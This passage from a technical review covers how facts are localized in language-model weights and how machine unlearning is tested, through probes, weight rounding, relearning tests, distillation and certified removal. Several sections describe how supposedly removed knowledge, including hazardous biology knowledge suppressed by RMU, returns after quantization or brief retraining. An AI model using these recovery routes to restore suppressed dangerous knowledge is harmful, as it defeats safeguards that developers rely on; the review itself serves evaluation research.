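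Bayazit and colleagues then removed all the weights that appeared in any of the three masks. This raised target perplexity by an average of 1,984, compared with 379 for one mask. Independent effects add in log-probability, so they multiply in perplexity. The three groups in this test started at an average perplexity of about 168, so one mask multiplied it by about 3.25 and the union by about 12.8. Three masks with independent effects would have multiplied it by 3.25³, or about 34. If the sets of weights had been backing each other up, removing them together should have raised perplexity even more than that, so the larger increase from the union isn't evidence that it removed further copies of the fact.

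This is a rough calculation from averages, and some of the union's effect was general damage. The increase in perplexity grew from 0.7 to 44.9 on control facts and from 0.4 to 4.7 on ordinary text. The paper also prints identical figures for combining masks for three different groups of facts, which is almost certainly a copying error, so the 1,984 may be unreliable. If that figure is right, the union shows that a single mask left some recall for the others to remove. Many partial contributions to one mechanism would explain this at least as well as several complete copies.

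Bayazit and colleagues also removed additional weights at random to see whether the facts came back, as they might if the mask had only upset a delicate balance among the weights. The facts did not recover significantly. This makes it less likely that the suppression depended on one exact combination of weights, but it doesn't show how many copies of a fact the network stores.

### Separate masks for each task

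Elhelo and colleagues adapted the method to test whether a model uses the same parts for a fact when the question changes form. They trained a separate mask for each combination of fact and task, such as the capital of France in an open question or in a multiple-choice one. The masks applied to whole neurons and attention heads in OLMo 2 and Gemma 2 models with 7 to 27 billion parameters. These models already answered the questions well in every task, so the masks had an ability to remove.

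Their loss made three demands on the chosen parts, plus a penalty on their number:

- Setting the parts to zero should lower the probability of the right answer to chance, which is 0 for an open question, 0.25 with four options and 0.5 for a true-or-false statement.
- The parts should be enough to restore the answer. The researchers replaced "France" with meaningless letters such as "xx", then put back only the chosen parts' values from the original prompt.
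- Neither intervention should affect the same fact in other tasks, or other facts in the same task.

For multiple-choice and true-or-false questions, the loss also rewarded moving the model's probability to the wrong options. This discouraged masks that only made the model unable to process the question format.

The main example used facts about countries' official languages in OLMo 2 7B. The masks lowered accuracy on the targeted fact and task by 29–89%, depending on the task. Accuracy on the same fact in other tasks, and on other facts in the same task, changed by at most 8%. Restoring the chosen parts recovered 69–102% of the accuracy lost when the subject was missing. None of these tests reused wordings from the search. In Gemma 2 27B, accuracy fell by 10–93% on the target and changed by at most 2% elsewhere.

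The masks for different tasks had no parts in common because the search excluded any part that an earlier mask for the same fact had used. When Elhelo and colleagues dropped this rule, the masks still barely overlapped. On average, two masks shared 5% of the neurons in either, compared with 0.4% for random sets from the same layers.

A similar separation appeared during training. If all tasks drew on one store, a fact that a model can use in one task should be available in any other task it has learned to do. Across 105 saved versions of OLMo 3 7B, this prediction failed for 47.9% of the 1,031 pairs of facts and tasks that allowed a test. For a 32-billion-parameter model, the figure was 50.3%. A statistical test also rejected the idea that one number for each fact and one for each task could explain the model's confidence. Particular combinations of fact and task accounted for 23% of the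 variation in confidence in the final 7B model.

A single weak store of the fact might also explain the training results, at least in part. Recognizing the right answer among four options takes less knowledge than producing it, so a model with one weak store could pass the multiple-choice test long before it could answer the open question. The pattern of failures fits this explanation. Leaving aside true-or-false targets, facts learned through tasks where the model produces the answer carried over to other tasks 40–90% of the time, compared with 3–42% for facts learned through tasks where it chooses or judges an answer.

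The masks are better evidence of separate parts, but the third demand can hide parts that tasks share. Suppose open-ended questions about France depend on parts A and S, and multiple-choice questions depend on B and S. Ablating S would erase the fact in both tasks, so the search would reject S and return A for one task and B for the other. The two masks would share no parts, even though both tasks rely on S. Elhelo and colleagues argue that a general mechanism for reading out answers in one task can't explain their masks, because removing it would damage every fact in that task. This rules out such a mechanism among the parts they found, but a shared part like S could still be among those they didn't select.

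Removing S could take the fact out of every task at once, so a developer would want to know about it. Removing only A leaves the fact available through B, and step-by-step reasoning seems to use such alternatives. As described earlier, reasoning recovered much of the accuracy that the Gemma 2 9B masks had removed on facts about landmarks. Elhelo and colleagues then applied the masks for other tasks and, for each fact and answering style, counted only the mask that did the most damage. Direct answers lost at most 8% of their accuracy, but answers after reasoning lost 11–31%, which suggests that reasoning draws on parts associated with several tasks. Choosing the worst mask each time may exaggerate the gap if results after reasoning are noisier.

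### Repeating the search to count copies

Elhelo and colleagues warn that a mask for one task shows that a set of parts matters for that task, but not how many other sets could do the same job. They also warn that restoring an answer does not prove that the set holds the whole fact. They propose repeating the search for the same fact and task, excluding the parts already found, to see whether other sets pass the tests of necessity and sufficiency.

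These searches might count the steps of one mechanism as separate copies of the fact. Suppose the model recalls the capital of France through a chain in which A identifies France and B turns that signal into "Paris". A passes both tests, because ablating it erases the answer and restoring it in a prompt without the subject brings the answer back, since B still works and receives A's signal. If the next search excludes A, B also passes, because ablating it erases the answer and restoring its output supplies "Paris" directly. The searches would then return two non-overlapping sets, even though the network has only one copy of the fact.

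Under the stricter definition of sufficiency used here, in which the researcher ablates everything outside the set, two non-overlapping sets can't both be sufficient and erase the fact when ablated. Neither A nor B is sufficient alone. If ablating a set R erases the fact, the rest of the network isn't sufficient, so no set within the rest can be sufficient either, assuming that adding parts never breaks a set that works. A researcher who wants to count copies should therefore look for separate sets that are each sufficient, without requiring each to be necessary.

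The search would take a lot of computing time. Elhelo and colleagues needed about ten hours per fact to train the masks for all the tasks, running two facts at once on a single processor. Their 437 main facts took about 2,200 processor-hours, and every extra round of searching would add to that.

### Upper and lower bounds

Searching for sets of parts that erase a fact and sets that can supply it together puts limits on the fact's redundancy. The number of parts in any mask that erases the fact, m, is an upper limit.

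The lower limit takes a short proof. Suppose a researcher has found r sufficient sets, no two of which have a part in common. Take any erasing set with fewer than r parts. Since each of its parts can belong to only one of the r sets, it must miss at least one of them completely. That set is still intact after the ablation. If extra parts never hurt recall, the intact set still produces the fact, whatever else remains around it, so the ablation has not erased the fact after all. Every erasing set must therefore have at least r parts, and

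r ≤ size of the smallest erasing set ≤ m.

The same argument works with the two kinds of set exchanged, which gives limits on spread:

| Finding | What it implies | Assumes that extra parts never hurt? |
|---|---|---|
| One erasing set of m parts | Smallest erasing set has at most m | No |
| r non-overlapping sufficient sets | Smallest erasing set has at least r | Yes |
| One sufficient set of k parts | Smallest sufficient set has at most k | No |
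| r non-overlapping erasing sets | Smallest sufficient set has at least r | Yes |

The last row applies to masks from different seeds. If the three GPT-2 masks had shared no weights and had each erased the facts, they would have shown that every sufficient set contains at least three weights. This is a very weak lower bound on spread, and it gives no information about the number of copies.

The lower limits can fail when parts oppose each other. Suppose A and B each add 3 points to the score for "Paris", C subtracts 2, and the model needs 3 points to answer correctly. A and B are each sufficient alone, so the proof would imply that erasing the fact requires ablating at least two parts. But ablating only A erases the fact, because C still subtracts 2 from B's 3 points, leaving 1.

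Real models show signs of this. When Bayazit and colleagues left out the suppression term, the search removed 0.5% of the weights and perplexity on the target facts fell by 7.2, a slight improvement. In another test, they took a finished mask and restored the weights in random order. Perplexity on the control material rose at first, meaning the model got worse, and only later returned to normal. A researcher can check the assumption by adding random groups of parts to each sufficient set. This check can refute the assumption with a single failure but cannot prove it.

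Even where the assumption holds, the lower limit can be less than the number of ablations needed. If any two of a network's four parts are enough to recall the fact, there are at most two non-overlapping pairs, so the lower limit is two, but erasing the fact takes three ablations. Parts that every answer depends on cause a larger problem. If all recall goes through one final step, every sufficient set includes that step, so all the sets overlap and the lower limit cannot exceed one. Researchers usually leave such parts out of the count and keep them running. The lower limit then applies only to erasing sets made of the counted parts, since ablating the final step alone would still erase the fact.

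The upper limit from a mask is loose for a different reason. The search looks for weights whose removal erases the fact but spares other knowledge, and a smaller set may be enough to erase the fact alone. In the experiment without the control-facts term, the masks removed only 0.2% of the weights, or about 85,000, instead of 1.4%, and suppressed the target facts much more. A developer would reject such a mask because it damages other knowledge, but it gives a tighter bound on redundancy. A report should therefore distinguish the smallest set that erases a fact from the smallest set that erases it without affecting the control facts.

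The upper and lower limits on the size of the smallest mask are currently far apart. Existing masks give upper limits of tens or hundreds of thousands of weights, but they target groups of facts and only partly suppress them. The paths that Hochman and colleagues found can't raise the lower limit above one weight, because the paths may share layers and the model processes the rest of the prompt normally.

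### Tests on planted data

Nobody knows the true location of a fact learned in pretraining, so it is hard to tell whether a search has found the right parts. Comparing two searches only shows whether they agree. Chang, Thomason and Jia (2023), in *Do Localization Methods Actually Localize Memorized Data in LLMs?*, avoided this problem by planting information in weights they chose. They took 156 sentences defining things that became well known in 2021, after their models' training data ended. For each sentence, they picked a random 0.1% or 1% of the neurons across all layers and trained only those neurons' output vectors until the model had memorized the sentence. They then ran several search methods on the modified model and counted how many of the trained neurons each one found.

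One of the two best methods learned a mask that kept as few neurons as possible while the model could still recite the sentence. It left the attention heads intact. This mask searched for a sufficient set of neurons, the opposite of the search by Bayazit and colleagues. Another method ablated neurons one at a time and ranked them by the damage. The table gives the share of planted neurons that each method found when 0.1% of neurons were planted, as a range over the models tested.

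| Neurons the method could name | Learned mask (four models) | Ablating one at a time (three models) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1%, as many as were planted | 46–56% | 14–54% |
| 0.5%, five times as many | 68–94% | 27–91% |

Random guessing would find 0.1% and 0.5%, so both methods did better than chance. Chang and colleagues think learned masks do better than rankings because they choose neurons together, whereas a ranking treats each one separately. This fits the earlier point that single ablations miss parts that matter only in groups. But if a search selects five times as many neurons as were planted, at least 80% of its selections must be wrong, and counting them would overstate the size of the planted set fivefold.

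Planted neurons are also an imperfect standard for judging a search. Training may have put most of the information in a few of them, and if so, a search that leaves out the rest isn't really wrong. The planted neurons also weren't strictly sufficient on their own, since the unchanged network still had to process the prompt and produce the words.

Chang and colleagues also tested passages that the models had memorized during pretraining. When they ablated the 0.5% of neurons that the learned mask ranked highest, the share of tokens that Pythia 6.9B predicted correctly fell by 57.7 percentage points on the target passage and by 14.7 points on other memorized passages. In GPT-2 XL, the drops were 57.1 and 4.8 points. The other passages affected were often related to the target. For example, removing one mailing address harmed recall of other addresses. The search may have been imprecise, or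 the model may use some of the same neurons for all of them.

Chang and colleagues found that ablating about 300 neurons spread across 47 layers of GPT-2 XL erased a passage far better than ablating the same number in any one layer. The only exception was the lowest layer they tried, where the ablation also badly damaged other passages. They conclude that the model stores memorized text across many layers. This conclusion doesn't carry over directly to a fact like the capital of France. A passage has many tokens, each of which might depend on different neurons, and reciting it word for word differs from answering a question that is worded in several ways.

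Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026), in *LACUNA*, planted data on a much larger scale. They criticize the earlier test for training the chosen weights on the new sentence alone and for planting it in whole neurons. They continued pretraining OLMo models of 1 and 7 billion parameters on a mix of ordinary text and invented personal details, such as email addresses and driver's license numbers. They divided the 1,200 invented people into six groups and assigned each group its own random 5% of the maskable weights. Text about a person could change only the weights assigned to that person's group, while ordinary text could change all the weights.

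They then used three methods to remove information about the people in three of the groups and checked whether the methods had changed the right weights. Their score is the probability that a randomly chosen planted weight shows more sign of targeted change than a randomly chosen other weight, so 0.5 is chance. For email addresses in the smaller model, the best method scored 0.515, yet it suppressed the addresses almost as well as a comparison method that was given the locations of the planted weights and could change only those. The comparison method scored 0.915, as expected from its design. It also leaked the fewest email addresses after further training, but had no such advantage for phone and license numbers.

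This is the clearest evidence so far that a model can stop giving an answer without much change to the weights that hold it. It supports Hase and colleagues' explanation that tracing and editing results don't match because an edit can override information stored elsewhere.

The planted data cannot show how widely a model would spread a fact on its own, because the experimenters chose which weights would store it. Neither model could memorize the details well enough with masks covering 1% or 2% of the weights, so Boglioni and colleagues used 5%, which is hundreds of millions of weights in the larger model. But each group had about 200 people with up to 27 details each, so this limit applies to storing thousands of facts with a particular training method. A single fact could need far fewer weights.

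Boglioni and colleagues used their models to test removal methods rather than learned masks, but the models would suit a test of masks too. A researcher could search for a mask that erases one group of planted facts, repeat the search with several seeds, and check where the chosen weights lie. The three target groups' weights make up 15% of those available, so a random mask would have about 15% of its weights there. If masks from different seeds fell mostly within the planted weights but hardly overlapped, this would show that low overlap can come from different ways of breaking the same store. If they fell mostly outside the planted weights, the search would be suppressing the answer somewhere other than where the experimenters had put it.

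## Testing what remains after a fact has been removed

After editing a model to remove a fact, a developer can easily check whether the model still gives the answer. Even if it doesn't, the information may still be in the weights. Researchers in machine unlearning, the field that studies such removal, look for remaining information by asking about the fact in new ways, reading the model's internal values, inspecting the weights that carried the fact, rounding all the weights, and retraining the model. A positive result below means the test still finds the fact.

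### New wordings, tasks and languages

The simplest test is to ask for the fact in wordings and tasks that were not used in the removal. *LLM Unlearning Should Be Form-Independent* (2025) describes how the success of a removal depends on the form of the text. In tests of Llama 3, Mixtral and Aya 23, *Behavioral Forgetting Is Not Privacy in Machine Unlearning* (2026) found that removal in one language often carried over to closely related languages but could be much weaker in distant languages and other scripts. It could also carry over in only one direction, so that removal in language A worked in language B but removal in B did not work in A.

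If the model answers correctly more often than a model that never learned the fact, the fact is still in the weights. The comparison matters because some answers are easy to guess.

If a model no longer states the removed fact, that result applies only to the questions the researcher asked. No one can try every wording, and a model can recover the fact by reasoning step by step even when it fails to answer direct questions.

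### Reading the internal values

A probe is a small model that learns to read information from another model's internal values. To look for the capital of France in an edited model, a researcher could record the values at some layer while the model processes questions about many countries, then train a probe to name the capitals from those values. The training set must exclude France, or the probe could memorize "Paris".

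*Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) trained a probe at each layer to write out whole answers. Across three benchmarks and several removal methods, the model's internal values still contained much of the supposedly removed information, but its later layers had mostly stopped responding to it. The paper also warns that a model can fail every multiple-choice question even when such a probe can still read the answers.

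Probe results need to be compared with results from a model that never learned the material. *Erased, but Not Gone* (2026) tested methods for removing one category of picture from an image network. Four of them reduced the network's accuracy on that category to almost zero, but a simple probe still recognized 70–83% of the pictures. Some of the probe's accuracy could come from general knowledge, because features that a network learns from trucks can also help a probe recognize cars. *Probe-Geometry Alignment* (2026) therefore treats a probe's accuracy as a lower limit on the information present only if the researcher compares it with a suitable baseline.

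Another way to read the internal values is to copy them into a second model and see whether that model gives the answer. *TULIP* (2026) points out that if the second model already knows the fact, it may complete the answer by itself. In its experiments, a model that had never learned the fact could produce the answer equally well from values copied after a certain point in the network, which is better evidence that those values carried the fact. *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching* (2026) likewise uses a model trained without the target data as its baseline.

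If a probe fails to find a fact after an edit, that is only weak evidence that the fact was removed. If the edit stops the model from looking up the fact, the internal values won't contain it, even though the weights still do. A difference between the edited and original models isn't evidence that the fact survived, because Chen, Pal and colleagues (2026) found in *Unlearning Isn't Invisible* that removal itself leaves detectable traces in a model's outputs and internal values.

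### Inspecting the weights that carried the fact

Hong, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsic Test of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces*, looked directly at the weights. A researcher can convert a neuron's output vector into a score for every token. Some vectors mainly promote words about one subject. For example, one promotes "Harry", "wand" and "magic".

Hong and colleagues collected 285 of these "concept vectors" from Llama 2 7B and OLMo 7B. To check that each one mattered, they added noise to it and kept it only if the model's answers about that subject changed a lot while its answers about other subjects stayed similar. They then removed each subject with existing methods and measured how much its vector had changed. The table gives some of the results for Llama. Word overlap compares the 200 words or word pieces the vector promotes most before removal with those it promotes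 most after. The other columns compare the model's answers with its original ones. A score of 1 means no change.

| Method | Word overlap | Answers about the subject | Answers about other subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient difference (train against the subject, train for other material) | 0.988 | 0.131 | 0.235 |
| RMU (disrupt internal values when the subject comes up) | 0.999 | 0.157 | 0.204 |
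| MEMIT (edit selected feed-forward layers) | 0.813 | 0.036 | 0.349 |
| Damage the concept vector alone | 0.058 | 0.532 | 0.947 |

Gradient difference and RMU greatly changed the model's answers about the target subject but barely changed the concept vectors. They also changed answers about other subjects, so part of their effect was general damage. Damaging only the concept vector was far more selective but changed the target answers less. Hong and colleagues think other weights also hold information about the subject.

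An unchanged concept vector shows that something the model used to answer questions about the subject is still there, but not that the model can still reach it. In a test of ten subjects, however, the vectors still activated after unlearning. Their average activation fell only from 2.50 to 2.14 after gradient difference, and to 1.42 after DPO, which trains the model to prefer other answers. A changed vector shows only that one trace of the fact is gone, and others may remain. Hong and colleagues chose subjects with clear concept vectors, so the test may not work for a fact without one.

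Removal methods may leave these vectors intact, but targeting them does not necessarily work better. In *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025) compared three methods of choosing which vectors to change. On both models they tested, changing randomly chosen vectors gave a better balance between forgetting and keeping other knowledge.

The searches might have found the wrong vectors, so Lee, Hwang and colleagues stored some knowledge in a known set of vectors. They first trained the models in the ordinary way on 90% of 4,000 question-and-answer pairs about invented authors. They then taught the models the other 10% by changing only a random tenth of the neurons' output vectors. To remove that 10%, they changed either those vectors or an equally large random set elsewhere.

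Changing the right vectors worked no better than changing the wrong ones. Across four removal methods, two models and two scores, none of the 16 differences was statistically significant, and the smallest p-value was 0.31. With one method on Llama, for example, the balance score was 0.619 for the right vectors and 0.625 for the wrong ones. Lee, Hwang and colleagues conclude that a model can achieve the desired behavior through changes in many different places.

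When Lee, Hwang and colleagues changed the wrong vectors, they left the vectors that stored the information unchanged. The scores could not distinguish this edit from one that changed the vectors storing the information, so they are poor measures of what remains in the weights.

Editing the right weights might still make removal last longer. *Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024) proposes targeting the layers that look up a fact instead of those that later extract the answer, because a fact left in the model's internal values might be extracted by another route. Comparing how quickly the knowledge returns after each of the two edits by Lee, Hwang and colleagues would test this.

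### Rounding the weights

Developers often round a model's weights so that it uses less memory. This process, called quantization, can accidentally undo a removal. With N bits per weight, a simple version has steps of size

Δ = (largest weight − smallest weight) / 2^N.

Suppose the weights range from −0.8 to 0.8, and the removal changed a typical weight by 0.002. With 4 bits, the rounding step Δ is 0.1. If the original weight is equally likely to fall anywhere between two rounding boundaries, the chance that the change crosses a boundary is 0.002 / 0.1, or 2%. The other 98% of the weights round to the same values as in the original model. With 8 bits, Δ is 0.00625 and the chance of crossing a boundary is 32%. *QUAIL* (2026) gives this explanation for why small edits disappear.

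*Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2024) reports a case in which a model retained 13% of its original knowledge of some books after removal, but about 89% after its weights were then rounded. This is strong evidence that the information was still in the weights, because rounding gives the model no text from which to relearn the answers.

If rounding doesn't bring the fact back, the edit may simply have been large enough to survive the rounding. *KUDA* (2026) reports a removal method whose effects generally lasted through 8-bit and 4-bit rounding, though 4-bit rounding also reduced the model's general ability. With the method in *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026), 4-bit rounding raised the score for remaining knowledge by 9.4 points to 28.8 on news articles but lowered it by 5.4 points to 25.5 on books. In *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (2025),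 rounding did not restore the answers of a Yi-6B model whose accuracy had fallen from 78.9% to zero, but retraining brought accuracy back to 78.2%.

### How a relearning test works

A model can learn a fact from new training whether or not any trace of it remained. A relearning test therefore has to distinguish recovery from fresh learning. One way is to keep the target fact out of the retraining:

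1. Choose a group of facts that give no clues to one another, such as the years of unrelated events, and remove them all from the model.
2. Retrain the model on most of these facts, but keep some for testing.
3. Test the model on those remaining facts at regular intervals during retraining.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with the original model and with a model that never learned any of the facts.

If the removal only suppressed the facts, and suppressed them all in a similar way, retraining the model on some of them should improve its recall of the others. A model that has lost the test facts can't infer them from the years of other events. The following figures are invented and assume multiple-choice questions with four options.

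| Training steps | Edited model | Never-taught model | Original model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 26% | 25% | 85% |
| 10 | 55% | 26% | 86% |
| 50 | 74% | 29% | 86% |
| 200 | 78% | 31% | 86% |

The edited model starts near chance but regains much of its accuracy within ten steps, while the never-taught model barely improves. This is a positive result. To correct for guessing and for anything the retraining teaches, the researcher can calculate

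share recovered = (edited − never taught) / (original − never taught).

After 200 steps, the share is (78 − 31) / (86 − 31), or 85%. If the edited model's curve had followed the never-taught model's, the test result would have been negative.

A second version of the test retrains the model on the removed fact itself and measures only how quickly the model relearns it. If the edited model needs 20 steps and a model that was never taught the fact needs 100, the edited model saves 80% of the training. *Lost but not erased* (2026) used this approach with speech models that learned German before switching to French. When trained on German again, they reached 70% accuracy sooner than models that had never encountered German, including some that had learned English before French. Replacing the earliest layers with those of a model never exposed to German reduced the advantage most, so the original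 early layers evidently held much of what remained. However, recognizing the sounds of a language is a broad skill, and a single fact may leave a different kind of trace.

### What Deeb and Roger found

In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) used the first version of the test, mainly on Llama 3 8B. They tested three sets of facts from pretraining: the years of twentieth-century events, general exam questions, and questions about hazardous knowledge. They divided each set into five groups of 157 questions, removed the facts in all five groups from the model, retrained it on four groups and tested it on the fifth. They used ordinary text for the removal and multiple-choice questions for the retraining and testing.

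They tried gradient difference, RMU and training on wrong answers, and considered only edits that lowered accuracy on other material by 5% or less. For the retraining, they tried six learning rates and used the best result. Their measure was

recovery rate = edited model's accuracy after retraining / original model's accuracy after the same retraining.

The recovery rate was at least 88% for all three methods and all three sets. This slightly overstates how much knowledge came back, because it includes correct guesses. If the original model scored 80%, for example, a recovery rate of 88% would mean an accuracy of 70.4%. If guessing alone would score 25%, the edited model would have recovered 45.4 of the original 55 points above chance, or about 83%. Even so, most of the information must have remained in the weights.

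The results were different for invented birthdays, which Deeb and Roger first taught the model by fine-tuning. The recovery rate was still high after RMU but below 35% after gradient difference and training on wrong answers. A model that had never learned the birthdays reached at most 31.2% after the same retraining, so if the original model scored close to 100%, these two methods left little that the test could recover. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes superficial changes that are easier to reverse than those made by pretraining. If so, tests on invented facts, which much of the field uses, may make removal methods look better than they are.

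Deeb and Roger also checked whether their test could find information they had deliberately hidden. They taught a model invented birthdays by changing only the lower half of its layers, until it was 98% accurate. Then they suppressed some of the birthdays by changing only the upper half, which left the lower half's knowledge intact. Accuracy fell to 35% on the suppressed birthdays and 82% on the others. Retraining on some of the suppressed birthdays quickly raised accuracy on the rest to 83%.

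Failing to recover the facts doesn't prove that they were removed. Deeb and Roger point out that if an edit hid each fact in a different part of the network, retraining on some facts might not bring back the others.

### What the retraining itself can teach

Deeb and Roger could check a model that had never been taught the facts only in the case of the birthdays, because making one for facts from pretraining would require repeating the pretraining without them. For those facts, they chose questions whose answers seemed unrelated. Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, show how this can fail. They trained Phi-1.5, which was released before the invented-author data existed, on 100, 200 or 500 multiple-choice questions about some of the invented authors. Its accuracy then improved significantly on questions about other invented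 authors, who were not in its training data. The questions must contain patterns that help a model pick the right option without having learned the answer.

This objection could mean that Deeb and Roger's recovery rates are too high, but it probably can't explain most of the recovery. Feng, Xu and colleagues themselves cite an experiment by Łucki and colleagues in which a model scored 29.9% on biology questions after RMU. Retraining on just five examples from outside the removed material raised this to 62.4%, close to the original 64.4%. Five examples could hardly have taught the model the answers to hundreds of questions.

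The choice of retraining text can also make a test miss what remains. Feng, Xu and colleagues found that relearning tended to take fewer examples when the retraining text had the same format as the removal text. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) found that texts with a similar sentence structure restored removed answers better than texts on the same topic. After 50 steps of training against the target, for example, texts on the same topic restored nothing, while texts with a similar structure restored answers in only a few updates. Failure to restore a fact with one set of retraining texts is therefore weak evidence that the fact is gone.

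A model may also fail to recover a fact because the removal damaged the model too badly. Control facts can reveal this problem. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) retrained 11 edited versions of Llama 3.1 8B. The models edited with RMU and a variant of it regained 27 and 30 percentage points of accuracy. Those edits had changed the target behavior a lot but general behavior only a little. Models whose general behavior had collapsed regained little accuracy.

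Later studies retrain and score the models differently. *Erase or Hide?* (2025) retrains on 10% or 30% of the removed facts and tests the rest. In a separate test, it retrains on 1,000 general instruction examples, which are less likely to reteach the answers. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) keeps Deeb and Roger's split of 80% for retraining and 20% for testing, but averages accuracy over several passes through the data before choosing the highest value, which reduces the effect of a brief chance peak. *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) plots each model's gain from a common starting point of zero. Its own removal method resisted relearning better than three others but less well than retraining from scratch. Such a plot makes relearning speeds easy to compare but hides how much each model still knew at the start, so a report should also give the original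 scores.

### Moving the behavior to a new network

In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) found two models with nearly the same outputs but different amounts of remaining knowledge. They trained one small model on English and Korean and another on English alone, then trained the bilingual model to match the English-only model's predictions on both languages until the predictions were almost identical.

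When they trained both models on Korean, the formerly bilingual model learned it much faster than the English-only model. A new network, which they had trained from random weights to match the same predictions, learned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model. The results were similar when they removed multiplication and division from a model trained on arithmetic. This suggests that training the old network to match outputs hid its knowledge without removing it, and that the new network didn't acquire that knowledge from the same training.

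A developer can suppress unwanted knowledge in the usual way, then train a new network to imitate the suppressed model (distillation). In the experiments with Korean and arithmetic, this made relearning much slower than suppression alone did, in some cases nearly as slow as in a model that had never seen the material. The developer doesn't need to find every copy of the knowledge, because the new network doesn't reuse the old weights. But the new network can still learn any knowledge that shows in the suppressed model's outputs. The weakest arithmetic result came from a suppressed model that still answered 6.8% of the multiplication and division questions correctly, compared with 1.3% for the best one.

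Training a whole new network is expensive, so Lee, Foote and colleagues also tried damaging the old one and repairing it by distillation. The starting weights are

(1 − α) × suppressed weights + α × β × random noise,

where α controls how much of the old network to discard and β controls the strength of the noise. A higher α made relearning slower but the repair more costly. At the strongest setting, the method resisted relearning as well as a model retrained without the unwanted data and used 60–80% as much computation.

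The gains were smaller in a more realistic test on hazardous knowledge in Gemma 2 2B. The method slowed relearning, but some other methods achieved a similar balance between removal and general ability, and scores on a general knowledge test were 4.88% lower on average. Lee, Foote and colleagues suspect they trained the repaired model too little, since they used only 0.015% as much data as was used in the original pretraining. These experiments involved languages, arithmetic and large bodies of knowledge, so they don't show how well distillation would remove a single fact.

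### Do redundant facts return more easily?

There appears to be no direct evidence on whether facts with higher measured redundancy return more readily after removal. The definitions do suggest a reason why they might. If an edit disables exactly the parts in a smallest erasing set, repairing any one of them brings the fact back, because the others alone are too few to erase it. Suppose retraining has a 20% chance of repairing each disabled part, independently of the others. With m disabled parts, the chance that the fact returns is

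1 − 0.8^m.

This is 20% for the all-of-three network, 36% for the two-of-three network and 49% for the one-of-three network.

However, the prediction depends on the edit. If the developer disables every part of the all-of-three network, retraining has to repair all three to restore the fact, and the chance of that falls to 0.8%. The chance falls because the edit removed more than it needed to, not because the fact became less redundant. Real edits usually change many weights slightly, and some parts may be easier to repair than others.

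The closest evidence comes from *A Mechanistic Perspective and Circuit-Guided Difficulty Metric for Unlearning* (Cheng, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), which identified examples that were especially easy or hard to remove, found the circuits behind them, and used these circuits to predict how hard other examples would be to remove. On the invented-author data, the average removal score across methods was 61.1 for examples predicted to be easy, 57.8 for the standard set and 43.7 for examples predicted to be hard. The hard examples depended on longer paths that reached later layers.

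A long path can lack redundancy, because breaking one necessary step is enough to erase the fact. Cheng and colleagues also measured how well removal worked, not how easily the information returned. *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (2026) found that removal did less harm to other knowledge in models that kept different kinds of knowledge more separate, but separation is also different from redundancy.

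A researcher could test this directly by measuring the redundancy of several hundred facts, removing them all by the same method, and retraining the model on a separate group of removed facts. The researcher should compare facts with similar log-odds both before and after removal. Otherwise, a fact might return faster just because its log-odds were higher to begin with.

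## What the measurements can support in a certificate of removal

A developer who has removed someone's home address from a model may have to certify the removal to that person, a court or a regulator. "The address is gone" could mean any of these:

- An expression claim: the model did not give the address in answer to the questions in the test.
- An effort claim: nobody can get the address from the model within a stated budget, such as access to the weights, 1,000 training examples and ten hours of computing.
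- A training-data claim: the model is statistically like one that never trained on the document containing the address.

The relearning experiments showed that a model can pass the test for an expression claim and still fail the test for an effort claim. If other documents contain the address, a training-data claim can be true of a model that still gives it.

### The definition of certified removal

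Guo, Goldstein and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models*, gave the training-data claim an exact form. Training involves chance, so a training procedure A applied to a dataset D can produce many different models, each with some probability. Let x be the example to remove, D∖x the data without it, and M the removal procedure. M achieves ε-certified removal if, for every set T of possible models,

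e^(−ε) ≤ P(M(A(D), D, x) is in T) / P(A(D∖x) is in T) ≤ e^ε.

The upper probability is for training on everything and then removing x, and the lower one is for training without x from the start. If ε is 0, the two procedures produce every kind of model equally often. If ε is 0.1, the ratio stays between about 0.905 and 1.105. A looser version adds a second parameter, δ:

P(M(A(D), D, x) is in T) ≤ e^ε × P(A(D∖x) is in T) + δ,

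and the same must hold with the two probabilities exchanged. Roughly, δ is the largest allowed probability that the limit set by ε fails.

The guarantee is strong because T can be any set of models, including all those from which a particular attack extracts the address. Suppose the attack succeeds on 1% of models that never trained on x. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.0001, it can succeed on at most 1.105 × 1% + 0.01%, or about 1.12%, of the edited models. The limit is the same whether the attacker asks questions, inspects the weights or retrains the model. But a large ε offers little protection. With ε = 10, an outcome with a 1 in 100,000 chance in models never trained on x could have a 22% chance after removal.

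Guo and colleagues built a removal procedure for linear classifiers that estimates how the best weights would change without x, then makes that change. The result is close to a retrained model, but the small difference can still reveal that x was in the data, for example when a weight that would be exactly zero without x keeps a tiny value. To hide this difference, they add a random term to the loss during the original training. In a test on recognizing scenes, with ε = 1, the classifier allowed more than 10,000 removals before it needed retraining. Each removal was over 250 times faster than retraining, and accuracy fell from 88.6% to 83.3%. The classifier used features from an image network trained on public data, and the guarantee did not cover that network.

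### Why the guarantee is hard to extend to large networks

The calculation requires a convex loss. With the penalty on large weights that Guo and colleagues use, such a loss has exactly one best set of weights, and one can compute a limit on how far those weights move when x is removed. A language model's loss is not convex, so leaving out one example could send training toward a different minimum, and Guo and colleagues say their method doesn't support such models. The calculation also needs a matrix with a row and a column for every weight, which would have 6.4 × 10^19 entries for a model with 8 billion weights. Finally, the developer has to add the random term during training, so the method can't certify removals from a model already trained without it.

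Newer methods add noise while fine-tuning the model, and the survey *SoK* (2026) describes several that give guarantees for non-convex losses. The noise reduces the model's accuracy. *On Optimization Complexity of Second-Order Certified Unlearning* (2026) points out that enough noise would certify any training algorithm, so a useful definition of certified unlearning must also require the model to perform well.

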